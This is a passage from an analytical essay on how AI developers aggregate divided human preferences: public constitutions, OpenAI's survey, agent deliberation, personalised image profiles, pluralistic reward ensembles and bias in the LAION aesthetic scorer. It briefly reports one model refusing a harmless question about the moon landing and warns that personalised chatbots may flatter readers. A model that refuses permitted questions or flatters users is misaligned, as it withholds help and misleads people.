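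On the harbour question, this formula gives "the default should be a photograph" a score of zero if none of the 45% agree. "The default should be a watercolour" scores whatever share of the 55% accept it. If that share is below 72%, neither statement passes, and the model still has to draw harbours without guidance from the constitution. A high threshold produces a text that both groups support, partly by leaving out what they disagree about.

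About half the ideas in the public text overlapped with those in Anthropic's, which had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public text put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

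| Test | Public text | Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from paired comparisons by hired raters. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means that Anthropic's version would win about 53% of the time, and the gap was only just statistically significant. The public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's version refused to answer.

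The public version was based on input from a representative sample of Americans, but its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of American views than the other model's, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public version declined more often to give an opinion. The result fits the case for agreeing on principles first, since people may want an impartial assistant rather than one that shares their opinions, and a tally of their opinions wouldn't reveal that.

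*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that a more democratic kind of alignment is possible. The experiment shows that public drafting did little to lower measured quality. But because it compared two texts under one training method, it doesn't show whether either text serves a divided public better than pooled ratings would. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution.

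### OpenAI's survey and who had the last word

OpenAI started from its Model Spec, a public document it had already written to describe how it wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged answers to prompts on which opinions were likely to differ. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, each with four candidate answers. The researchers had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of the company's models. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

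OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants hadn't reviewed the Model Spec, so the 80% doesn't mean that they approved of four fifths of it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would help test this by showing how far agreement falls.

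The researchers used two methods to find amendments that would close the gaps. In one, a researcher read the responses, proposed amendments, and had a model check whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model proposed amendments and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. The first method picked up subtler points, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. The second is easier to extend to many more people.

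OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company says that changes to its highest-ranking rules are the least likely to succeed. The reviewers weighed risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also notes that participants judged answers in isolation, so they might rate erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence.

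Those worries are reasonable, but the survey gave participants no chance to consider them, and the researchers didn't ask them about the final proposals afterwards. Participants judged individual outputs, and OpenAI supplied the reasons and the rules, which is almost the reverse of what Gabriel recommends. In its 2026 account of how it maintains the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of consultation, but staff from across the company continue to approve the final text.

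### Machines that draft and deliberate

Deliberation takes time, and few people can spare it for every disputed rule. One response is to let a model do the drafting. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, participants give their opinions on an issue, and a model drafts candidate statements for the group from those opinions and participants' criticisms. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often prefer these statements to those of human mediators. That is encouraging for drafting, but such statements may make poor principles for a generator, because a vague statement can win a group's approval more easily than one that settles the issue.

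The Habermas Machine still needs people to contribute during the discussion. Anthis and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested agents that deliberate in people's place. Each agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts and revises the group's policy. The task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

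In the main study, 746 Americans each tried three procedures:

- In the first, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four agents that played other people.
- In the second, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion.
- In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, also using four invented interviews.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants completed after each procedure, but based on the published effect sizes, the share is about 58% when participants compared the three procedures directly and 40% for ratings they gave along the way.

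The study also can't show that agents can reconcile 746 people, because each participant was in a discussion with four simulated people and no other participants. Participants were evenly split on how agents compared with a discussion among humans, which none of them had experienced in the study.

An earlier experiment used 5,947 simulated deliberations to study what gives an agent influence. Each agent's result was scored by how similar the group's budget was to the one wanted by the person the agent represented. The score was 100 minus half the total difference between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on four equal shares, the differences add up to 40 points, so the similarity is 80.

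An agent had more influence if it spoke later or if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the hope that the better argument will win. People who can afford a better model, or who know how to instruct one, could have a larger say, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they haven't tested this.

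Participants also changed their own preferred budgets more when they joined the discussion (by an average of 15.4 percentage points) than when an agent represented them (13.9). The difference is small, but it matters to people who value deliberation for making participants reconsider. Some participants felt they had lost control, and one complained that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs.

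### The case for letting developers write the text

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company writes so much down. A public text lets people tell a fault from an intended behaviour, and it gives staff in different departments a shared basis for decisions. OpenAI argues that more capable models will still need one, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It also argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would decide. Developers might reasonably doubt that agreeing on written principles first is necessary, because they know what their models can do, see misuse that the public doesn't, and have to produce a coherent text.

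The design also limits how much the company's views bind users. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions on serious harm, applies to everyone. The rest are defaults that users and developers can override. Tone and style are among the easiest to change, and a model may infer from context that a user wants something different. Under a text like this, the harbour dispute would be only about the default for users who give no hint of what they want.

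These are good reasons to have a written text, but most of them don't require the company to write it. A citizens' assembly could write hard rules and defaults too, if the company told it about the risks. Anthis and colleagues think agents could help by discussing private corporate or government information that most people aren't allowed to see. But the person an agent represents would then have to trust a conclusion without being able to check the reasons for it, which falls short of public justification.

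The experiment by Huang and colleagues may be the best evidence for developers, because who wrote the principles seemed to matter little. Models trained on the public's principles and on Anthropic's were of about equal quality. A developer could conclude that consulting the public adds little, while a supporter of consultation could answer that it does little harm to quality and makes the result easier to defend. I would give the supporter's reading more weight if the public's principles had been tested on the questions that divide people most, but the selection rule removed many of those.

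According to their research group, MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 article that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about morals. Gabriel would presumably reply that a fair enough process could supply the legitimacy. OpenAI's survey didn't test that, because the company kept the final decision for itself.

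### When agreed principles conflict

People agree on a principle most easily before they know what they will have to give up for it. Anthis and colleagues ran into this when they first had agents write policies in ordinary language. In all 1,000 deliberations, the drafting model stopped at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people they represented were readily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, so this is weak evidence about human groups, but the pattern is familiar from politics, where almost everyone supports both privacy and security until lawmakers have to choose between them.

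OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its staff can often reach real consensus, especially once they write the trade-offs down precisely enough to make a disagreement concrete. This may not hold for the general public, since colleagues at one company have more in common and have to reach a decision. Still, it suggests that precise drafting can resolve some disputes as well as expose them.

To see how often principles conflict in practice, Buyl and colleagues applied the 21 example statements from the Collective Constitutional AI project to two public sets of chatbot comparisons. They used GPT-4o to judge which of two answers, if either, each principle favoured. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

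In one of their illustrations, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. Raters following the same three sensible principles (be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety) may still prefer different answers. A rater who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, while one who puts reassurance first may prefer to tell the user to relax and get some sleep.

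There is also no easy way to fix the problem by rewriting the principles. Buyl and colleagues explain that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but creates more conflicts. Making each principle narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Ranking the principles in a strict order would settle every conflict, but a trivial gain on the first principle would then outweigh a large loss on the second.

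Even when the principles agreed on which answer was better, human raters preferred the other answer in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the raters had never seen these 21 principles and GPT-4o's reading of them may differ from a person's. The figures show that a list of reasonable principles poorly describes how people judge answers, but not that people would ignore a list they had agreed to.

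In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles can remove the need for someone to decide which facts matter and which principle takes priority. When raters record only which answer is better, their reasoning is lost, and a model can look faithful to its principles when the raters' own judgement has settled the hard cases. Razeghi wants developers to record why one principle took priority over another, as judges do in written opinions.

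He also warns that compliance audits can miss errors, because they often use fixed pairs of answers, while a model in use writes its own. If each error is scored from 0 to 1, the error rate in the audit can differ from the rate in use by as much as the total variation distance between the two sets of answers. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer appears, the same measure that Anthis and colleagues used for budgets. For example, if a model asks a clarifying question in 30% of its replies and the audit contains no such replies, the distance is at least 0.3, so an audit that finds no errors could miss an error rate of 30%.

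Courts handle the same difficulty by deciding cases, and OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law. OpenAI adds worked examples of borderline cases to show how its rules apply. Whoever selects those examples has much of the power that the public was supposed to exercise by agreeing on the principles.

A citizens' council would be one way to share that power. Conitzer and colleagues suggest representative panels and elected representatives, which could interpret principles as well as draft them. Anthis and colleagues imagine committees of agents whose proposals other committees discuss and revise. A council that met regularly could rule on real conflicts, give reasons and amend principles that had unacceptable consequences. In the harbour case, its members would know that one principle leads to photographs and the other to watercolours before choosing between them,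 but they might then argue for the principle that favours the style they like.

No council could rule on every conflict if conflicts arise in 15% to 20% of comparisons. It would have to decide a sample, and developers would have to train a model to extend its decisions to the rest. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that this training is difficult. They inferred how human raters prioritized the principles from the raters' choices, then did the same for each model. In one dataset, the reward models they trained on the ratings reversed the human order for 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles. Two chatbots tuned with those reward models reversed it for 44% and 71% of pairs, slightly more than before tuning. The chatbots were small and may simply have been bad at choosing between two answers in a prompt, so larger models might preserve a council's priorities better.

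## The case for several answers instead of one

The harbour dispute arises only because everyone gets the same default. A picture generator can draw a photograph for one person and a watercolour for another, and neither has to see the other's picture. Supporters of personalisation (adjusting outputs to one user's known or predicted tastes) conclude that nobody needs to aggregate tastes of this kind.

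If the generator always identifies each user's group correctly, everyone gets their first choice and average welfare is 1. This nearly doubles welfare when the 55% value watercolour at 0.1, because the best single style then averages 0.55. If they value it at 0.9, giving everyone a watercolour already averages 0.945, so personalisation adds only 0.055.

The generator will also guess wrong sometimes. Suppose it picks each user's favourite with probability $q$ and otherwise produces the other group's favourite. If the majority values watercolour at $v$, average welfare is

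$$q + 0.55\,v\,(1-q).$$

With $v = 0.1$, personalisation beats giving everyone a photograph if $q$, the chance that it is right about a person's taste, exceeds 52%. With $v = 0.9$, $q$ must exceed 89% for personalisation to beat giving everyone a watercolour. The case for personalisation therefore depends on how well a system can infer taste, especially when an acceptable compromise exists.

### Inferring a taste from a few ratings

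Since most people give too few ratings for a reward model of their own, researchers share nearly all of the model and fit only a short list of numbers, a vector, to each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes user $i$'s score for an output as a weighted sum of $J$ base scores that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y).$$

The Bradley–Terry model then applies to these personal scores. Developers learn the base scores $\phi^j$ from all users' comparisons, so a new user's ratings only have to determine the weights $\lambda_i^j$. These methods are called low-rank because a few base scores replace a huge table of scores for every user and output.

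Two base scores are enough for the harbour:

| | Photograph | Watercolour | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second base score | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Weights of 1 and 0 give the majority's ranking, and weights of 0 and 1 give the minority's. Someone with weights of 0.5 each ranks watercolour first, photograph second and neon third, a ranking that neither group shares. The model can therefore represent people who fall between the groups. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same structure and presents this as an advantage over methods that sort users into fixed categories, such as demographic groups. It also reports that the method works for new users with little data.

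Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), also estimates how uncertain the vector is. A network called an encoder reads some of a user's comparisons, $D_i$, and returns a bell-shaped distribution $q(z\mid D_i)$ over possible vectors $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. In a simplified form, training maximises this sum over all users:

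$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_{D_i}\log\sigma\big(r(y^+,z)-r(y^-,z)\big)\Big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term favours vectors that predict the user's choices. The second, with strength $\gamma$, pulls every user towards a common starting distribution, so a few odd answers don't produce an extreme profile. Developers then train the generator with many values of $z$, so that it can respond to whichever vector the encoder infers for a real person.

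A toy version shows how quickly evidence can build up. Suppose there are only two possible vectors, one for each harbour group, and people answer against their own taste a fifth of the time. Before any ratings, a user has a 45% chance of belonging to the watercolour group. If she picks a watercolour over a photograph once, the chance rises to 77%, and after three such picks in a row it is 98%. Real tastes have many more dimensions, so they take more ratings to estimate.

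Beyond what RLHF needs, the method only needs several comparisons that developers know came from the same person. Standard records don't show which comparisons share a rater, but Poddar and colleagues point out that this information is easy to keep when raters answer in batches.

### Midjourney's move to profiles

The image generator Midjourney shows how individual defaults can replace a shared one. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the software previously filled gaps in a prompt with preferences that generally reflected the combined tastes and biases of its community. The company then released a test version of personalisation, which required at least 200 ratings or likes. Midjourney's version 6 guide, *Personalization*, explains that users ranked pairs of pictures and could set their profile's influence on the result from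 0 to 1,000.

A later update, Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, let users keep several profiles for different projects. It cut the minimum to 40 ratings, and Midjourney told users to expect a fairly stable profile by 200. When version 7 came out in April 2025, people had to rank about 200 pairs before they could use it, and personalisation was on by default, according to Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model*.

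By 2026 Midjourney relied on profiles even more. *V8 Alpha*, its March announcement of a test release, said the company was still working on the default look and urged users to turn personalisation up to the maximum. Version 8.1 followed on 30 April, and people had to unlock a profile to use it, according to *Version*, the company's guide to its releases. The current version, 8.2, offers a larger pool of pictures for building profiles. *Version 8.2* also says that the new version reflects personal taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, but gives no figures.

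Midjourney still pools users' ratings, in addition to using them for individual profiles. The company said in *V8.1 Updates* that the ratings were helping it improve the quality of 8.2 for everyone.

The writer gwern tested an early version with 5,445 ratings. He found that the profile helped him avoid the generic "Midjourney look" of bright colours and single centred figures, but felt he gained very little after about 400 ratings. He blamed the choice of pairs. If someone prefers a De Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the reason could be the medium, the subject, the colours or a flaw in one picture.

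Many of the choices were also predictable. If the system can already predict a choice with probability $p$, the answer supplies on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. An even choice supplies 1 bit and a 95% predictable one supplies 0.29, so gwern thought that 50 well-chosen pairs might give better personalisation than 1,500 or more of the kind Midjourney was showing him. Another user in the same discussion had ranked about 2,000 pictures, mostly poor ones, and still felt that the profile had captured some key tastes. These are two people's impressions of an early version, and later updates may have fixed some of the problems.

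### How much a personal profile adds

A controlled study found more modest results. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures from around 200 people. About 15 people rated each picture on a slider from bad to excellent. The resulting model, PAMELA, predicts a person's rating from the picture, its prompt and description, the person's demographic details and a vector for that person.

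A new user has no vector yet, so the software builds one from 15 pictures that she has rated. It averages the numerical descriptions of those pictures, giving highly rated ones more weight, and finds the five earlier users with the most similar averages. It then blends their vectors. Maerten and colleagues compared the predictions with those of the pooled scorer HPS v3:

| Test on people outside the training data | PAMELA | HPS v3 |
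|---|---|---|
| Which of two pictures one person rates higher | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Which of two pictures people rate higher on average | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| Rank correlation with one person's ratings | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The gain for individuals is two percentage points, and the vector may not be the cause, because PAMELA had learned from other ratings in the same study and HPS v3 had not. Maerten and colleagues also tested the model without the vector on three datasets. On average, removing it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 71.9% for new users, whose vectors had been guessed from 15 pictures. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.2% for people whose vectors had been learned from a long history of ratings in the training data.

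PAMELA's accuracy also depended on how many pictures each new user had rated. With five, it was about 64%, no better than HPS v3's. With 25, it was 65%, below the result for 15. Maerten and colleagues compared these settings on the test users and reported the best one, which probably makes the headline figure slightly too high.

Maerten and colleagues also looked at pairs of pictures that different people ranked in opposite ways, where the case for personalisation should be strongest. PAMELA got 61% right for known users and 55% for new ones. A pooled score gives everyone the same answer, so it is right half the time if opinion splits evenly. If opinion splits 55 to 45, as in the harbour example, siding with the majority is right 55% of the time. The result for new users is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned their individual tastes. Some of the difficulty comes from near-ties.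 Across the whole test set, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they excluded pairs that a person had rated almost equally.

Better predictions are only useful if people like the pictures that result. In a further experiment, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, a generator drew them, and the software kept the one with the best predicted score, for up to five rounds. Six people from the training data then made 7,650 blind comparisons, which gave these scores on an Elo scale:

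| How the software chose the picture | Score |
|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for another participant | 1038 |
| No optimisation | 1016 |
| HPS v3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of a personal profile. The 27-point gap means that people would prefer a picture made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Pictures made for the person beat HPS v3 pictures by 106 points, and pictures made for somebody else beat HPS v3 pictures by 79, so about three quarters of the advantage came from having a better scorer and only a quarter from using the right person's profile. Personalisation seems to help people with long rating histories, but this study gives little reason to expect it to help much when someone has given only a dozen ratings.

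### Offering several views without profiling anyone

A system can also serve different tastes without knowing which user has which taste. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralism in 2024. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means taking on a particular perspective when a user asks for it. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

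For the harbour, an Overton-pluralistic generator would show a photograph and a watercolour side by side and let each user choose. A steerable one would follow a request or a profile. A distributionally pluralistic one would produce photographs 55% of the time and watercolours 45% of the time for every user. This last policy reflects the population accurately but often gives people the style they like less. Its average value to users is 0.53 if the majority values watercolour at 0.1, and 0.73 if the majority values it at 0.9. Always producing the best single style does better in both cases, at 0.55 and 0.945.

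Developers still need to know which views exist and how common they are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Daniel Halpern and co-authors, replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of several. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs,

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1[r_k(y)>r_k(y')] = p(y,y').$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of reward model $r_k$, the indicator is 1 when that model scores $y$ above $y'$ and 0 otherwise, and $p(y,y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. For the harbour, two reward models with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 reproduce all three splits exactly, while the single pooled fit missed each by 18 percentage points.

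Halpern and co-authors prove that the ensemble can be small. To bring the average calibration error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of models needs to grow only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. They also prove that developers can leave out extreme outliers and stay nearly calibrated, and that a limited number of comparisons is enough to learn an ensemble. But a nearly calibrated ensemble might also omit a group of 1%, because a group that size can change any split by at most one percentage point.

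Shapira, Xiong and Singh report in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that the learned reward models differed meaningfully from one another and matched the splits in people's preferences better than a single model did. Each reward model can be used to train a separate version of the generator. The system can then pick a version at random or show outputs from several.

The method needs neither names nor predefined groups, but without them it can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose half the users rank photograph first, watercolour second and neon third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Users then split 50–50 on every pair. An ensemble in which one model ranks watercolour, photograph, neon and the other ranks them in reverse gives the same splits, but it would offer watercolours and neon pictures to people whose favourites are photographs and neon pictures.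 Collecting two answers from each person and keeping them linked could reveal the mistake.

The Habermas Machine drafts one statement for a whole group, while *Generative Social Choice* (2023) selects a slate of several and gives groups a more direct guarantee. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement represents $n/k$ people, rounded up or down if necessary. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if people can be assigned to statements in this way without leaving any group of at least $n/k$ people with a shared complaint. A group has such a complaint if, for some level $\theta$, its members all rate the same other statement at $\theta$ or higher and all rate their assigned statements below $\theta$.

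When the numbers divide evenly, a simple procedure meets this condition:

- Find the statement that the $n/k$ most satisfied of the remaining people rate as highly as possible, judged by the least satisfied of those $n/k$.
- Assign it to those people and set them aside.
- Repeat until nobody is left.

To see why it works, suppose a group did have such a complaint, and consider the first round in which the procedure removed a member of the group. The whole group was still present at the start of that round, so there was a statement that $n/k$ people rated at $\theta$ or higher. The procedure must have chosen a statement at least that good, so the departing member also rated the chosen statement at $\theta$ or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

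In practice, a language model has to predict how each participant would rate a new statement and write statements that suit a subset of them. The 2023 paper's trial distilled free-text opinions from 100 participants into five statements, each representing 20 people. In tests, the drafting step consistently produced statements with high agreement. However, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model's predictions are, and drafting for larger groups is harder because the prompt grows with each participant.

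A 2025 sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, allows statements to use different amounts of a resource, such as space. It keeps the balance requirement because a slate that gave equal space to a common opinion and a rare one could mislead readers.

The same idea suits generators that return several pictures at once. In a grid of four, each picture would represent a quarter of the users. The harbour population would get two photographs and two watercolours. Out of every 100 users, the last quarter would contain 5 photograph fans and 20 watercolour fans, and it would get a watercolour because none of them ranks that option last. A group smaller than a quarter is not guaranteed a picture of its own.

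### Decisions that people still have to share

Some outputs have to be shared. A city that commissions a mural of its harbour can't show a different one to each passer-by, and colleagues who write a report together need the same text. Other outputs affect people who never asked for them. gwern noticed that many of the Midjourney pictures he was asked to rank seemed intended for spam, cryptocurrency scams or fake people. A profile might please the person making such a picture, but it gives no weight to the people the picture deceives.

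Developers therefore have to limit what a profile can change, and users may disagree about those limits. Hard rules with adjustable defaults, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, let individuals choose the style but don't settle which choices count as style. Political and sexual content, which divided people in OpenAI's survey, is where some users would most value having their own settings and where others would most object to those settings. For these questions, personalisation changes the collective decision from what the system should output to what individuals may choose.

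Personal profiles also rely on shared choices. A user who hasn't rated anything yet gets a default based on other people's ratings, unless the company makes everyone build a profile first, as Midjourney has done. Low-rank methods can only combine the base scores they have learned. If those scores don't separate good ink drawings from bad ones, no set of weights will give an ink enthusiast what she wants. Small groups are more likely to have this problem because they contribute few ratings.

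### Privacy and narrower exposure

A profile is also a record of someone's taste, which raises privacy concerns. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) proposes testing whether a generator can make things that a particular person might plausibly create or share. It treats real user data as inaccessible for privacy reasons and uses synthetic images instead, which makes it harder to check whether personalisation works for real people.

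Developers could collect less demographic data. Removing it from PAMELA lowered accuracy for new users only from 70.6% to 70.3%, so asking for age, gender and nationality may not be worthwhile. Users' ratings may reveal some of this information anyway. The pictures that Maerten and colleagues optimised for younger people were consistently more saturated, which suggests that a taste for saturated colours may be a clue to someone's age.

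*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts variational preference learning to federated training, in which users' devices learn from local data and send model updates instead of the data. It gives each participant a local distribution over preference vectors. This reduces the need to store everyone's choices centrally, though model updates can still leak information.

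The last objection is that people who always get what they already like may stop encountering anything else. Suppose a user picks watercolours over photographs nine times out of ten, and the model starts out equally likely to produce either. Tuning to her profile with $\beta = 1$ gives her a photograph one time in ten. With $\beta = 3$, she gets one only one time in 730, so she has few chances to discover that her taste has changed.

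In two separate runs for one user, PAMELA's optimiser turned a prompt about plants and raw concrete walls into a scene in a "mystical forest". Maerten and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the profile captures a real preference. That is reasonable, but a user who kept asking for plants might get tired of being shown forests each time.

A shared default can narrow what people see too, since everyone gets the same look, and gwern valued his profile because it took him away from that look. Midjourney's users can also weaken personalisation, turn it off or switch between profiles. Personalisation seems more worrying for text, where a chatbot that adapts its political answers to each reader may reinforce beliefs that nobody else gets to challenge, or start to flatter the reader.

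The PAMELA study measured which picture people preferred at the time, so it can't show whether their tastes narrowed later. A better test would randomly assign some users to personal profiles and others to the shared default for several months, then let both groups choose from the same wide selection.

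## Whose ratings are counted, and is disagreement error?

Pooling everyone's ratings works well when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. If they differ in taste or values, pooling favors some raters' preferences over others', and the result depends on whom the developer recruited.

### How repeated answers separate error from taste

The contractors who rated answers for OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They might all have had the same preferences and answered wrongly 16% of the time, or they might have made no mistakes and split 84 to 16 on every pair. Either way, two raters would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Adding more raters wouldn't show which explanation is right, but asking the same raters the same questions again would. They would repeat their own choices only 73% of the time if they disagreed because of errors,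 but every time if they disagreed because their tastes differ.

More generally, let a share $p$ of people prefer one output, and let everyone answer against their own preference with probability $e$, independently each time. Write $s$ for the chance that a person gives the same answer twice, and $a$ for the chance that two different people agree. Then

$$2s-1=(1-2e)^2, \qquad 2a-1=(2p-1)^2(1-2e)^2, \qquad \frac{2a-1}{2s-1}=(2p-1)^2.$$

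The error rate cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is 1 when everyone has the same preference and 0 when people are evenly divided. For photograph against watercolour, it is 0.01. If people answer wrongly a fifth of the time in this comparison, they repeat their own choice 68% of the time but agree with one another only 50% of the time.

A stable average is weak evidence that individual raters agree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, although individual people's ratings correlated at only about 0.40. The difference comes from averaging over many people. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, the averages of two groups of 60 correlate at 60 × 0.4/(1 + 59 × 0.4) = 0.976. So if a developer's second batch of raters reproduces the first batch's average scores, this shows only that the batches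 were large enough.

### Who trained the LAION aesthetic scorer

The choice of raters can shape a picture generator before anyone fine-tunes it. LAION, a non-profit, released a model that predicts how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Developers use it to select training pictures and to grade generated ones. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the model's training data to three collections.

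| Collection | Pictures | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530, mainly photographs | members of an English-language photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

Fifty people supplied 87% of the ratings in the Simulacra collection. At least half of the pictures in Simulacra and in LAION-Logos had only one rating, so nobody can tell whether a low score was a mistake or a matter of taste. AVA has enough ratings to show disagreement, and its creators found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. The LAION model learned only the average score, which discards information about disagreement.

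Schuhmann explained in a video that he weighted the three collections equally because this worked best according to his own taste. He also invited others to improve the model, but LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

### What the scorer keeps and removes

LAION used the model to filter LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned pictures. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures filtered this way. Caldas Vianna puts their number at about 600 million in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*. Researchers also use the 6.5 subset to fine-tune generators.

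Pictures whose captions mention women are more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, while those whose captions mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims are less likely. To see how the model scores art, Taylor and colleagues ran it on images from New York's Metropolitan Museum and from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mainly modern Western art.

| Works | Number | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
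|---|---|---|---|
| Met: European paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 35 |
| Met: Asian art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 60 |
| Met: Islamic art | 13,054 | 15 | 0 |
| Met: Egyptian art | 13,269 | 3 | 0 |
| Met: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |
| Met: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 7 | 0 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 2,151 | 539 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0 |

Only 177 of the Met's 249,351 images scored 6.5 or higher, and 55 of those were of works by the Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

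Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, which judges art by white Western tastes. The scores only partly support that. Greek and Roman art has a prominent place in the Western tradition, yet none of it reached 6.5 either, so the model probably gives low scores to images of three-dimensional objects regardless of their origin. The audit allows for this and suggests that the model mostly measures photorealism, which is plausible because it learned from so many photographs. Showing that the raters caused the pattern would require training the same model on the same pictures with ratings from different people. A watercolour of a harbour might still pass the filter, since 26 of the 177 top-scoring works are watercolours, but an abstract picture of one almost certainly wouldn't.

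### Demographic bias in image reward models

The LAION model ignores the prompt, while PickScore, ImageReward and HPS score how well a picture suits one. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested in 2026 what happens when software pushes these scores up. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the random noise $\varepsilon$ that it starts from:

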